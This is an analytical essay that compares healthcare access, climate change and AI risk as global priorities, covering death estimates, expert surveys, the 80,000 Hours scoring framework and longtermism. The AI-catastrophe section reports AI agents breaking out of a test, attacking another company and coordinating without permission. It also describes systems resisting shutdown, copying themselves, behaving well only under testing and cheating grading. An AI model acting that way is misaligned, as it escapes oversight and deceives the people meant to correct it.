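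Attributing deaths to warming is imprecise and can produce both undercounts and overcounts. Grist explains that doctors rarely record an illness or death as climate-related, even when someone arrives with heat stroke during a record heatwave. But studies of tick-borne disease may attribute infections to climate change when the cause is suburbs spreading into woodland. The heat figure also leaves out any deaths from cold that milder winters have prevented.

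Heat deaths are rising, while deaths from lack of care have mostly been falling. WAM's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026) reports that annual heat deaths were nearly 36% higher after the Paris climate agreement than in the decade before it. Preventable child deaths have fallen by more than half since 2000. This difference in trends is a reason to give climate change more weight than its present toll suggests, though the difference may be shrinking. According to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), progress on health is slowing and in some areas reversing.

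### Harm from AI so far

AI has no comparable death toll. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions privacy violations, discrimination and fraud using deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) as harms people already suffer every day. The UN panel's list from July 2026 is similar. But there is no widely accepted estimate of how many people AI harms each year, or how badly.

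AI's present harm is hard to measure, partly because official records seldom mention AI. If a fraudster clones a man's voice and persuades his mother to send her savings, her bank just records a fraud. Public collections of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, so a rise in their totals may reflect more harm or only more coverage. It is also hard to know how much of the harm would have happened without AI, since the same fraudster might have robbed someone else with an ordinary phone call. Climate researchers handle this problem by modelling a world without human-caused warming, but nobody has a similar model of a world without AI.

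We can still be fairly confident that AI does less harm today than the other two problems. AI would have to be killing about 1,000 people a day to match the heat deaths from climate change, and a toll that large would be hard to miss.

| Problem | Best current figure | Years covered | How researchers got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of good healthcare | 8.6 million deaths a year | 2016 | Compared patients' death rates with those in 23 rich countries |
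| Climate change | About 370,000 heat deaths a year | 2016–2023 | Modelled heat deaths with and without human-caused warming |
| AI | No worldwide estimate | – | Individual incidents and examples |

### How bad could climate change get?

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that climate change will be hugely destructive but won't end civilisation. He relies mainly on the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. By his reading, the world will most likely warm by 2–3°C, and most of the Earth would still be habitable at 6°C, the level reached in the worst cases. The Lancet researchers give a somewhat higher range of 2.6–3.4°C for the end of the century, though they say action since 2016 has brought it down from 3–3.5°C.

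Todd says that even with 5°C of warming, wheat yields in temperate regions would most likely rise by about 18% because the growing season would be longer. Maize yields near the equator would fall by about 24%, which could cause famine there. But these changes are relative to a future without climate change, in which harvests would probably be much better than today's. Since 1961, research and innovation have raised crop yields by about 200% despite the warming so far. If a field that yields three tonnes today would yield five in 2100 without climate change, a 30% loss would leave 3.5 tonnes, still more than today.

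He makes the same argument about income. The most pessimistic economists think climate change could cut the world's output by 30%. But if the economy grows by 2.5% a year, it will be about six times larger in 75 years. Todd concludes that our descendants would be 4.2 times as rich as we are (6 × 0.7) instead of six times. He slightly overstates this, because a larger economy has to support more people if the population grows. With a quarter more people, the average person would be about 3.4 times as rich (6 ÷ 1.25 × 0.7). His conclusion that people would be richer than today still holds unless income per person would otherwise have grown by less than about 0.5% a year.

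A collapse might start with one terrible year in a few places, even though Todd is right about the averages. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues describe critics who object to studying each hazard separately. These critics want to divide a risk into the hazard, the number of people exposed, how vulnerable they are and how everyone responds. In a drought, the response may do more damage than the lack of rain. If grain-exporting countries ban exports to protect their own citizens, people in importing countries can starve even when the world has enough food.

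In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp, who co-wrote that review, and other colleagues argued that scientists should study such chains and had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including the collapse of societies and even human extinction. Matthew Burgess and two co-authors replied in the same journal that catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated, and that climate research already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

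Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different research. Many studies examine what very high emissions would do to temperatures and harvests. Far fewer trace the consequences through trade, politics and war, where Kemp and colleagues think the greatest danger may be.

The dispute is really about three mechanisms:

- **Cascading failures.** A failed harvest raises prices, high prices cause riots, and a government falls. Trade and food stores can absorb such a shock, but trade can also spread it. In 2025 extreme drought affected 51.8% of the world's land for at least a month, according to Mail & Guardian, so many regions can suffer in the same year. That doesn't prove that their harvests would fail together.
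- **Conflict.** Shortages of food and water might make wars more likely. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is compared with ordinary causes of war, such as weak governments and old rivalries. For existential risk, what matters most is whether nuclear powers would be drawn in.
- **Tipping points.** Part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, may pass a threshold after which it keeps changing even if temperatures stop rising. Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds are. Some of the changes would take centuries, which would give people time to move but would also make the damage very hard to reverse.

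Todd argues convincingly against the view that warming will probably destroy civilisation. His argument is less convincing as evidence of a limit on how bad things could get, because a richer world can still fall into a disastrous war, as Europe did in 1914, when it was richer than it had ever been. Todd does not dismiss the extreme cases, and thinks the chance of more than 6°C of warming over the next century is similar to the chance of a large nuclear war.

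### How AI could cause a catastrophe

AI might escape human control. Many safety researchers expect "instrumental convergence", which means that staying on and gaining resources would be useful for almost any goal a system has, since it can't achieve the goal once it's switched off. A capable system might therefore behave well during testing, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to stop it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked another company. The independent evaluator METR found in August that many of them had coordinated without permission. Nothing catastrophic followed, but the incident is evidence that some of the early steps toward escaping control are possible.

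An obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe if its user wanted one. It might help a terrorist group design a virus, or a government shut down an enemy's power grid. Better control over AI would do little to prevent this, because the system would be doing what its user asked.

Concentrated power is a slower danger and need not kill anyone. Rulers have always needed workers, soldiers and officials, who could strike, desert or refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, a small group that controlled the best systems would no longer need their cooperation. The permanent dictatorship in Greaves's example could begin this way.

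Competition between companies and countries makes each of these outcomes more likely. A company that delays a product to test it properly may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer everyone to slow down.

### How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is?

Much of the debate started from figures Toby Ord published in 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. These estimates were one philosopher's judgements, made before ChatGPT existed, and are now mainly of historical interest, as are the older surveys. In the AI Impacts survey of thousands of researchers, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

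The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was meant to make such judgements more reliable by having participants debate each other. They included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting other events. The specialists' median forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' was about 0.4%, and months of discussion did little to close the gap.

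Saeri and colleagues asked about a shorter period and a much lower threshold. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030, rating only the risks they knew about. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual.

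At the end, every expert chose the three risks that worried them most. The table gives the results for three risks near the top of both rankings.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 as things stand | Chance with cost-effective precautions | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
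| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

In these probabilities, "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible damage on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Lack of good healthcare kills a million people about every six weeks, and heat made worse by climate change kills as many in less than three years. Heat also cost workers about $1.07 trillion in potential income in 2025, ten times the financial threshold, though not all of that heat was due to warming.

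The estimates therefore depend heavily on the threshold. As Saeri and colleagues point out, forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% for 2030. The Delphi study's 21.5% is the probability of a very bad event, so it isn't comparable with Ord's one in a thousand for climate change, which is the probability of an end to humanity's prospects.

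The experts did not agree on which AI risks matter most. Each picked three of 24 risks, and only 26.8% chose the most popular one, compared with about 12.5% for any given risk if they had picked at random. The top five risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close to rank them with confidence. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th for severity.

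The overall danger could still be large despite this disagreement, just as people can agree that a city is dangerous while disagreeing about whether its traffic or its crime is worse. But the disagreement makes AI harder to treat as a single item on a list of priorities, because work on cyberattacks may do nothing about concentrated power. We also can't add the 24 probabilities together, because one event, such as a major cyberattack, could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

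Some experts have since become more worried. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. His reason is that training rewards models for high scores, and they are learning to cheat the grading. His warning is still one person's judgement, and "high" could mean 10% or 60%.

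### Why AI experts disagree

Field notes that public estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from below 1% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). To find out why experts differ so much, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 111.

Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted more caution. So people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe often start from different views of what AI will be.

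The clusters overlap more than public arguments suggest. About 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% may think that people who say 50% are exaggerating and still want researchers to work on the risk.

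Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research. About 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Respondents who knew more about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI (15%, compared with 41% of the rest).

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. Field gave each participant a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. One passage is not much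 education, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

The sample has problems too. Only about ten of the participants were safety researchers, and most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. People with strong opinions about AI safety may also have been more likely to answer. When the survey was taken, 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. The rapid progress that the UN panel has since described makes that position harder to defend.

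The disagreement about goals and off switches can be at least partly tested. Researchers can give a system a task, try to stop it halfway and see whether it resists. Such experiments can't settle what a much more capable system would do, but they can move the argument beyond whether AI is "really" a tool.

### Counts, models and judgements

The figure of 8.6 million deaths from lack of care is an estimate of deaths that have already happened. Researchers can check the method in places with good records. They can improve care in one district and compare its death rate with that of a similar district nearby. Even if the estimate is off by a million or two, lack of care kills more people than heat does.

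Forecasts of warming depend on physical models, which scientists can test against the temperatures of past decades. The models are more reliable at 2–3°C than at 6°C, because no modern society has experienced anything like 6°C of warming. Estimates of the worst cases also depend on assumptions about how governments would behave, which physics can't supply. For example, a climate scientist may understand how a drought develops but have little idea whether it would start a war.

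AI has no long record of similar disasters, and no accepted model to use instead. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight on extinction, and Yampolskiy and LeCun differ by a factor of at least 99. Asking more people would make the average estimate more precise but not necessarily more accurate.

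The 21.5% figure for AI looks more precise than the estimate of half a million to a million deaths from aid cuts, but the aid estimate is based on much more data. The weak evidence on AI does not justify setting the risk at zero, because it is compatible with high estimates as well as low ones. An official who uses these figures should try several values for AI and see whether the decision changes. For healthcare, one estimate with a modest margin of error will usually be enough.

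## How can unlike problems be scored on one scale?

A death from malaria, a degree of warming and a small chance of human extinction have no common unit, so anyone ranking the problems behind them has to convert them to a shared scale. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has published its conversion table. The charity asks where one more person or dollar would do the most good, so a huge problem can be a poor choice if many people are already working on it.

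80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the question into three parts. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Solvability is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling those resources. As ratios, the three multiply to the good done per extra dollar:

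good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

"% of problem solved" is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way, which leaves good done per dollar.

In a hypothetical example, the world spends $10 million a year on a disease. Curing everyone would save a million healthy life-years, and doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem.

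- Scale: each 1% of the problem is worth 10,000 healthy life-years.
- Solvability: a 100% increase in spending solves 10%, so a 1% increase solves 0.1%.
- Neglectedness: a 1% increase costs $100,000, so one dollar is an increase of 0.00001%.

Multiplying gives 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 healthy life-years per dollar, or $100 per healthy life-year. The second $10 million saves 100,000 healthy life-years, so dividing dollars by life-years gives the same answer more quickly. Splitting the calculation into three parts is useful for problems like AI, where nobody can say what the next $1,000 would achieve but people may be able to guess each part separately.

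### Adding points

The inputs can differ by factors of thousands or millions, so 80,000 Hours converts them to points on a logarithmic scale. An increase of two points means a factor of ten, and an increase of one point means a factor of about three. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, people can add the points instead of multiplying the ratios. The table gives the main conversions.

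| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Scale: healthy life-years saved each year | Neglectedness: yearly spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
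| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

The full version also has columns for world economic output and the incomes of the poorest two billion people. A problem that fits several scale columns gets its score from the one that gives it the most points.

All the inputs in the next table are illustrative. The life-years for healthcare assume about 30 healthy years lost for each of the 8.6 million deaths a year that Kruk and colleagues estimated. Those for malaria assume 600,000 deaths a year and 50 years lost per death, because most of the dead are small children.

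| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% off extinction risk: 14 | $100 million: 6 | 1%: 4 | 24 |
| Climate change | 0.1% off extinction risk: 12 | Over $100 billion: 0 | 1%: 4 | 16 |
| Healthcare access | 250 million healthy life-years: 13 | $300 billion: 0 | 10%: 6 | 19 |
| Malaria alone | 30 million healthy life-years: 11 | $4 billion: 3 | 10%: 6 | 20 |

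In this example, AI scores 8 points higher than climate change, a factor of 10,000. Two of those points come from the assumption that AI is more dangerous, and the other six come from the claim that much less money is spent on it.

A total of 24 means that one extra person working on AI would cut existential risk by about one part in ten million. The inputs give the same figure. Another $100 million would pay for about 1,000 people, who together would remove 1% of a 1% risk, or one part in 10,000. Each person's share is a thousandth of that.

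Malaria scores one point higher than healthcare access, although treating malaria is part of healthcare. Malaria is about eight times smaller in scale, but spending on it is 75 times smaller. That gap understates the difference because the table stops at $100 billion. Extending it would give healthcare's $300 billion a score of −1 and malaria a two-point lead, which is a factor of ten. An extra healthy life-year costs about $12,000 for healthcare as a whole and about $1,300 for malaria.

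80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundaries. The warning applies to the charity's own list, where AI is split into several entries, including loss of control and concentration of power, while "climate change" covers everything from solar farms to sea walls. Research into low-carbon cement, entered on its own, would probably score better than climate change as a whole.

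Differences within a problem can matter as much as differences between problems. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* cites data in which the best health treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one, a difference of about 3.6 points on the points scale. The charity adds that errors in the original analysis exaggerated the top result, but the best treatments were still well ahead after correction.

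### Scoring AI again

The $100 million in the first example is out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it alone committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving also created the first version of the scoring framework and has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, so the method, the ranking and much of the money have a common origin.

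Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the field's main funders. Their entries add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals count some money twice and leave out company and government spending. At $1.85 billion, AI's neglectedness score falls from 6 points to about 3.5, and its total score falls from 24 to 21.5. If the method is right, an extra dollar for AI safety now does about an eighteenth of the good it did when the field had $100 million.

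Suppose that solving AI's problems would remove only 0.01% of extinction risk instead of 1%. A hundredfold cut is well within the range of expert disagreement. AI's scale score would fall to 10 points and its total to 17.5, between climate change at 16 and healthcare access at 19. 80,000 Hours regards a difference of three points or less as a close call and is reasonably confident only at four or more, so by its rule these three problems would be too close to rank.

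AI stays ahead of climate change here, even though the new inputs make climate change ten times more dangerous, because spending on AI risk is so low. The table also overstates climate change's score by stopping at $100 billion in spending. Counting all of the spending would lower climate change to about 13.4 points and put AI ahead by a factor of roughly 100. The same correction would lower healthcare by only one point, leaving it slightly ahead of AI.

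### What counts as spending on a problem?

Global climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and reached an estimated $2.1 trillion in 2025, according to the research group Climate Policy Initiative (2026). The full report, *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, shows that about 85% of the 2024 money came through domestic markets and that domestic private actors supplied 60% of the finance for cutting emissions. Much of this is investment, which people may make partly for the return. A company that builds a solar farm because solar power is cheap probably hasn't used up one of the best opportunities for a climate charity. *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission by India's government to the UN climate talks, also questions the scope and methods behind the headline figure.

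80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem. Its spending chart lists about $100 billion for climate change, from governments and grants, and leaves out wider climate finance. The distinction matters for ageing, because few institutes study how to prevent it but much ordinary medical research helps indirectly. The charity says it corrects for indirect work in the solvability score, since doubling a small direct effort achieves less if others have already tried the promising ideas. Two people could easily judge that correction differently.

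For health, the answer depends on whose money is counted. The $300 billion in the example is 80,000 Hours' rough figure for global health. Aid is a small part of that, at $39.1 billion in 2025 according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). The part that rich governments give directly was $17.6 billion in 2024 and is heading for its lowest level in almost two decades, according to the OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026).

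| Problem | Wider count | Points | Narrower count | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $2.1 trillion, all finance | −2.6 | $100 billion, governments and grants | 0 |
| Healthcare | $300 billion, global health | −1.0 | $39.1 billion, aid for health | 0.8 |
| AI safety | $1.85 billion, main funders in 2026 | 3.5 | $1 billion, alignment and control | 4 |

The three problems rank in the same order on any of these counts, with AI the most neglected. The gap between AI and climate change is 4 points on the narrower count, which gives AI a 100-fold advantage, and 6.1 points on the wider one, which gives it an advantage of more than 1,000-fold.

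The scale is too coarse for some decisions. Cutting health aid by a fifth adds only about 0.2 points to healthcare's neglectedness score. A minister deciding whether to restore the aid would learn more from an estimate of the deaths it would prevent.

### What 80,000 Hours concluded

The charity has ranked risks from AI first since 2016. That year, it rated work on them as more than a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. It now suggests that work on AI risks is "plausibly" about 100 times more effective than work on the best global health programmes.

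In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top tier of problems and placed it alongside global health. The charity's *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* gives the main reason as the amount of money already going to climate change. The charity had cited climate finance of about $640 billion a year for 2019/20, and the next estimate was $1.265 trillion. That was about ten times the funding for protection against pandemics and other biological threats, and more than 3,000 times the funding for work against factory farming.

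Projected warming by 2100 under existing policies also fell, from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C in 2024. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change will directly cause human extinction at less than one in a million. A risk that small would score only 6 points for scale, compared with 12 in the worked example.

Climate change can still score close to 12 points through the deaths it causes. The charity cites a projection from the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of countries especially exposed to warming, of 3.4 million deaths a year by 2100 if nobody restrains climate change. At 30 healthy years per death, that would be about 100 million healthy life-years lost each year. Other projections are much lower. A study by R. Daniel Bressler estimated 83 million extra deaths in total by 2100 with 4.1°C of warming, and 9 million with 2.4°C. This range is roughly comparable to the toll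 of major diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria, which is why 80,000 Hours puts climate change next to global health.

The charity thinks climate change is more solvable than most of its top problems. Emissions provide a clear measure of success, and AI safety has no measure as clear. Several climate policies have also worked already. German subsidies helped to cut the cost of solar panels by 92% between 2000 and 2020, and emissions per person in the UK have fallen by a third since 2007.

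80,000 Hours accepts that climate change also raises the risk of war between great powers, but thinks people can usually reduce that risk with fewer resources by working on war itself, for instance by making accidental nuclear launches less likely. It calls this a rule of thumb and concedes that cutting emissions might be the better way.

The charity says climate change and global health should both get more resources. Its advice is for one person choosing a career, assuming everyone else carries on as before. It doesn't imply that governments should move climate money to AI, and the list would have to change if everyone took the advice.

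The charity 80,000 Hours merged its separate tiers of problems into one ranking in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) and added the use of AI to seize power near the top. In the ranking Small Wars Journal reproduced in January 2026, power-seeking AI came first, followed by extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Global health was second from last on the main list, and climate change was last. 80,000 Hours describes the top three as nearly tied and says that even the problems at the bottom are far more pressing than most of what people work on.

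The list is not simply the output of the scoring table. The scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another, and 80,000 Hours doesn't believe such gaps are real. A very high score may just contain a mistake. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Work on a problem that looks unimportant may also prove useful in unexpected ways.

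The charity therefore adds other evidence and its own judgement. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes its policy of regularly surveying specialists and "generalist advisors who share our values". Advisers with other values might produce a different list. The lower half of the ranking may also go out of date, because 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on AI and no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to it.

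### Does money do less good as more of it arrives?

Neglectedness matters only if returns diminish. 80,000 Hours thinks they usually diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If raising spending from $100 million to $200 million solves 10%, the next 10% costs $200 million and the 10% after that costs $400 million, because people do the easiest and most useful work first. On this view, if two problems are equally solvable, a dollar added to $2.1 trillion of existing spending solves less than a thousandth of the share that a dollar added to $1.85 billion does.

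*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. Work on some problems brings no benefit until it is finished. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so the last million dollars of research is worth as much as the first. The essay suggests that making AI safe may be like this, if any flaw in the finished system could still be disastrous.

In other fields, people haven't done the best work first. Of the 76 British animal charities the author counted, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, where most of the suffering is, so a sensible newcomer to that crowded field could still do a great deal of good. Some climate campaigners promote nuclear power while others oppose it, and a simple count of resources would add the two together even if their efforts cancelled out.

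How quickly returns diminish can greatly affect the scores. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square root of total spending, so that a field with 100 times the money gets a tenth as much from each extra dollar. In the first worked example, spending on climate change was 1,000 times spending on AI, so AI's advantage from lower spending would be about 32 instead of 1,000. With the tenfold difference in scale, the total gap would shrink from 10,000 to about 320. If returns didn't diminish at all, only the tenfold difference in scale would remain.

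The essay also objects to the formula itself, arguing that because the middle terms cancel, anything could replace them, even the number of dragons in a fantasy series. The algebra is correct, but the objection is weak because the middle terms are there to make guessing easier, and people can at least guess how much doubling the resources would achieve. A more serious difficulty is that the formula breaks down for the most neglected fields, where nobody works yet, because any money would be an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

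In the comments, someone who had worked on the framework agreed that such objections probably narrow the gap between AI and climate change, but thought they wouldn't reverse the order. That seems right for the first set of scores, where AI leads by 8 points, but it's much less certain for the revised set, where AI leads by 1.5.

The framework also has a score for personal fit, worth up to 4 points, or a factor of 100. A gifted nurse who would be bored and ineffective in AI research should probably stay in nursing, even if the general ranking is correct.

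### How much can solvability vary?

Solvability is usually the hardest of the three factors to estimate. Thomas Kwa argued in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that errors in estimating it are limited. He starts from a typical problem, where doubling the effort gives a 10% chance of success. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times easier than the typical one, but such problems are rare. Nearly all problems should therefore lie within a factor of 100 of each other, which is 4 points on the scale.

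If Kwa is right, solvability alone can't overturn a gap of 8 points. A critic who thinks AI safety is 50 times less solvable than climate change would take only about 3.4 points off AI's lead. But the argument assumes logarithmic returns, and Kwa lists cases where that assumption fails. Some problems may be impossible. With others, such as teleportation, researchers wouldn't know how to begin. Clearing a heap of rubbish doesn't have diminishing returns, because each extra lorry removes about as much as the one before.

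AI safety might be a problem that no one has a workable plan to solve. One commenter points to a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, that it sees no promising approach to the core of the problem. Coefficient Giving is far more hopeful, saying that there are more promising projects than people to work on them and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its work. But a funder can find projects that look good without knowing whether they will prevent a catastrophe, so Coefficient Giving's account is better evidence that the field can absorb money than that the money will solve the problem.

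Another commenter argues that a problem may be neglected because it is hard to make progress on, which weakens the case for neglected problems generally. The commenter had looked for organisations that help people adapt to extreme heat and found none to fund. In such cases, giving a problem a high score for neglectedness without lowering its score for solvability exaggerates the total.

### Trading healthy life-years against extinction risk

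The comparison between healthcare and malaria measures both in healthy life-years. Comparing either with AI requires converting between healthy life-years and extinction risk. The 80,000 Hours table treats a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving a billion healthy life-years each year. The charity calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says they reflect its own judgement. It also acknowledges that its choice of measures is not fully up to date.

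We can test the rate by counting only people alive today. One per cent of eight billion is 80 million lives. If the average person has 40 healthy years left, the cut is worth 3.2 billion healthy life-years, so the table's figure looks low.

However, 3.2 billion is a single total, while the table's billion recurs every year and would reach 100 billion over a century, about 30 times as much. Someone who counted only living people would have to take three points off AI's scale score. In the first worked example, AI would drop from 24 to 21, which is a close call at two points ahead of healthcare. To keep the full 24, they would have to give weight to people not yet born.

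Which version is fairer depends on how long the health gains last. A bed net wears out in a few years and must be replaced, while the campaign that eradicated smallpox has saved lives every year since at almost no further cost. The table doesn't distinguish between short-lived and lasting gains, so anyone who uses it to compare health with AI should first say how many years of benefit a year's work produces.

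### The Copenhagen Consensus

Economists more often use cost-benefit analysis, which converts every benefit into money and divides the total by the cost. If a healthy life-year is worth $1,000, a vaccination programme that costs $10 million and saves 100,000 healthy life-years has $100 million in benefits and a benefit-cost ratio of 10. The Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg applied this approach to the world's problems in the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that produced its first ranking in 2004.

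The organisers asked specialists to write papers on ten global challenges, proposing solutions and estimating what each would cost and achieve. Other economists wrote critiques. A panel of eight economists, including several Nobel laureates, then questioned the specialists. Each member separately ranked the proposals according to how they would spend an imaginary $50 billion, and the median of these rankings decided the final order.

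In 2004, the panel ranked HIV/AIDS control first, vitamins and minerals for malnourished people second, and malaria control fourth. Three climate proposals (two carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol) ranked last among the 17 because the panel thought their costs would probably exceed their benefits. Expanding basic health services, the proposal closest to universal health coverage, ranked 13th. As in the points table, a narrow health project ranked above general healthcare.

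A second panel met in 2008 to allocate an imaginary $75 billion. It ranked vitamin A and zinc for children first out of 30 proposals. Research into low-carbon energy came 14th, and cutting emissions without such research came last, so climate change's rank depended on the proposed response. Thomas Schelling, a member of the 2004 panel, later said it was misleading to conclude that climate change itself belonged at the bottom. That panel had considered drastic proposals, and he would have ranked a more modest one higher.

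The economist Jeffrey Sachs objected that the budget was too small and that a panel of only economists was too narrow. A small budget favours vitamin pills, which work quickly and cheaply, over a new energy system or a national health service, which take decades to build.

Critics also disputed how the panel weighed costs now against benefits much later. Economists usually discount future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $7,600 today. At 1.5%, it is worth about $226,000. Most of the benefits of cutting emissions come late, so the choice of rate can move a climate proposal from the bottom of a ranking to near the top. It hardly affects the estimated value of a treatment that saves a child this year.

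AI was not among the challenges in 2004 or 2008. A panel could include it, but the result would depend on a guess about how much the spending reduces risk. Suppose that $1 billion of research cut the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800,000 lives on average, or 32 million healthy life-years if each person gained 40. At $1,000 per life-year, the benefit would be $32 billion, and the benefit-cost ratio of 32 would beat most projects. If the research cut the chance by only 0.0001 percentage points, the ratio would be 0.32 and the panel should reject it.

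## How much does the ranking depend on the value given to future people?

Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives on average, if we count only the people extinction would kill. Longtermists, who regard helping future generations as a key moral priority of our time, also count everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. There could be so many of these people that counting them determines the whole ranking.

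The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If we count only deaths, the larger difference is between peace and the smaller war, which would kill 7.92 billion of today's 8 billion people. The larger war would kill 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the smaller one could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time. If 100 trillion people would have lived after the recovery, the larger war would also prevent those lives, more than 12,000 times the number lost in the smaller war.

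### The longtermist argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, turn this thought into a claim about how to spend money today. Their argument has roughly six premises:

1. A happy life is worth the same whether someone lives it now or in 10,000 years.
2. The world is better with additional happy lives in it.
3. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people may live.
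4. Some events, above all extinction, would settle humanity's future for good.
5. People today can make those events less likely.
6. An uncertain benefit is worth its size multiplied by its probability.

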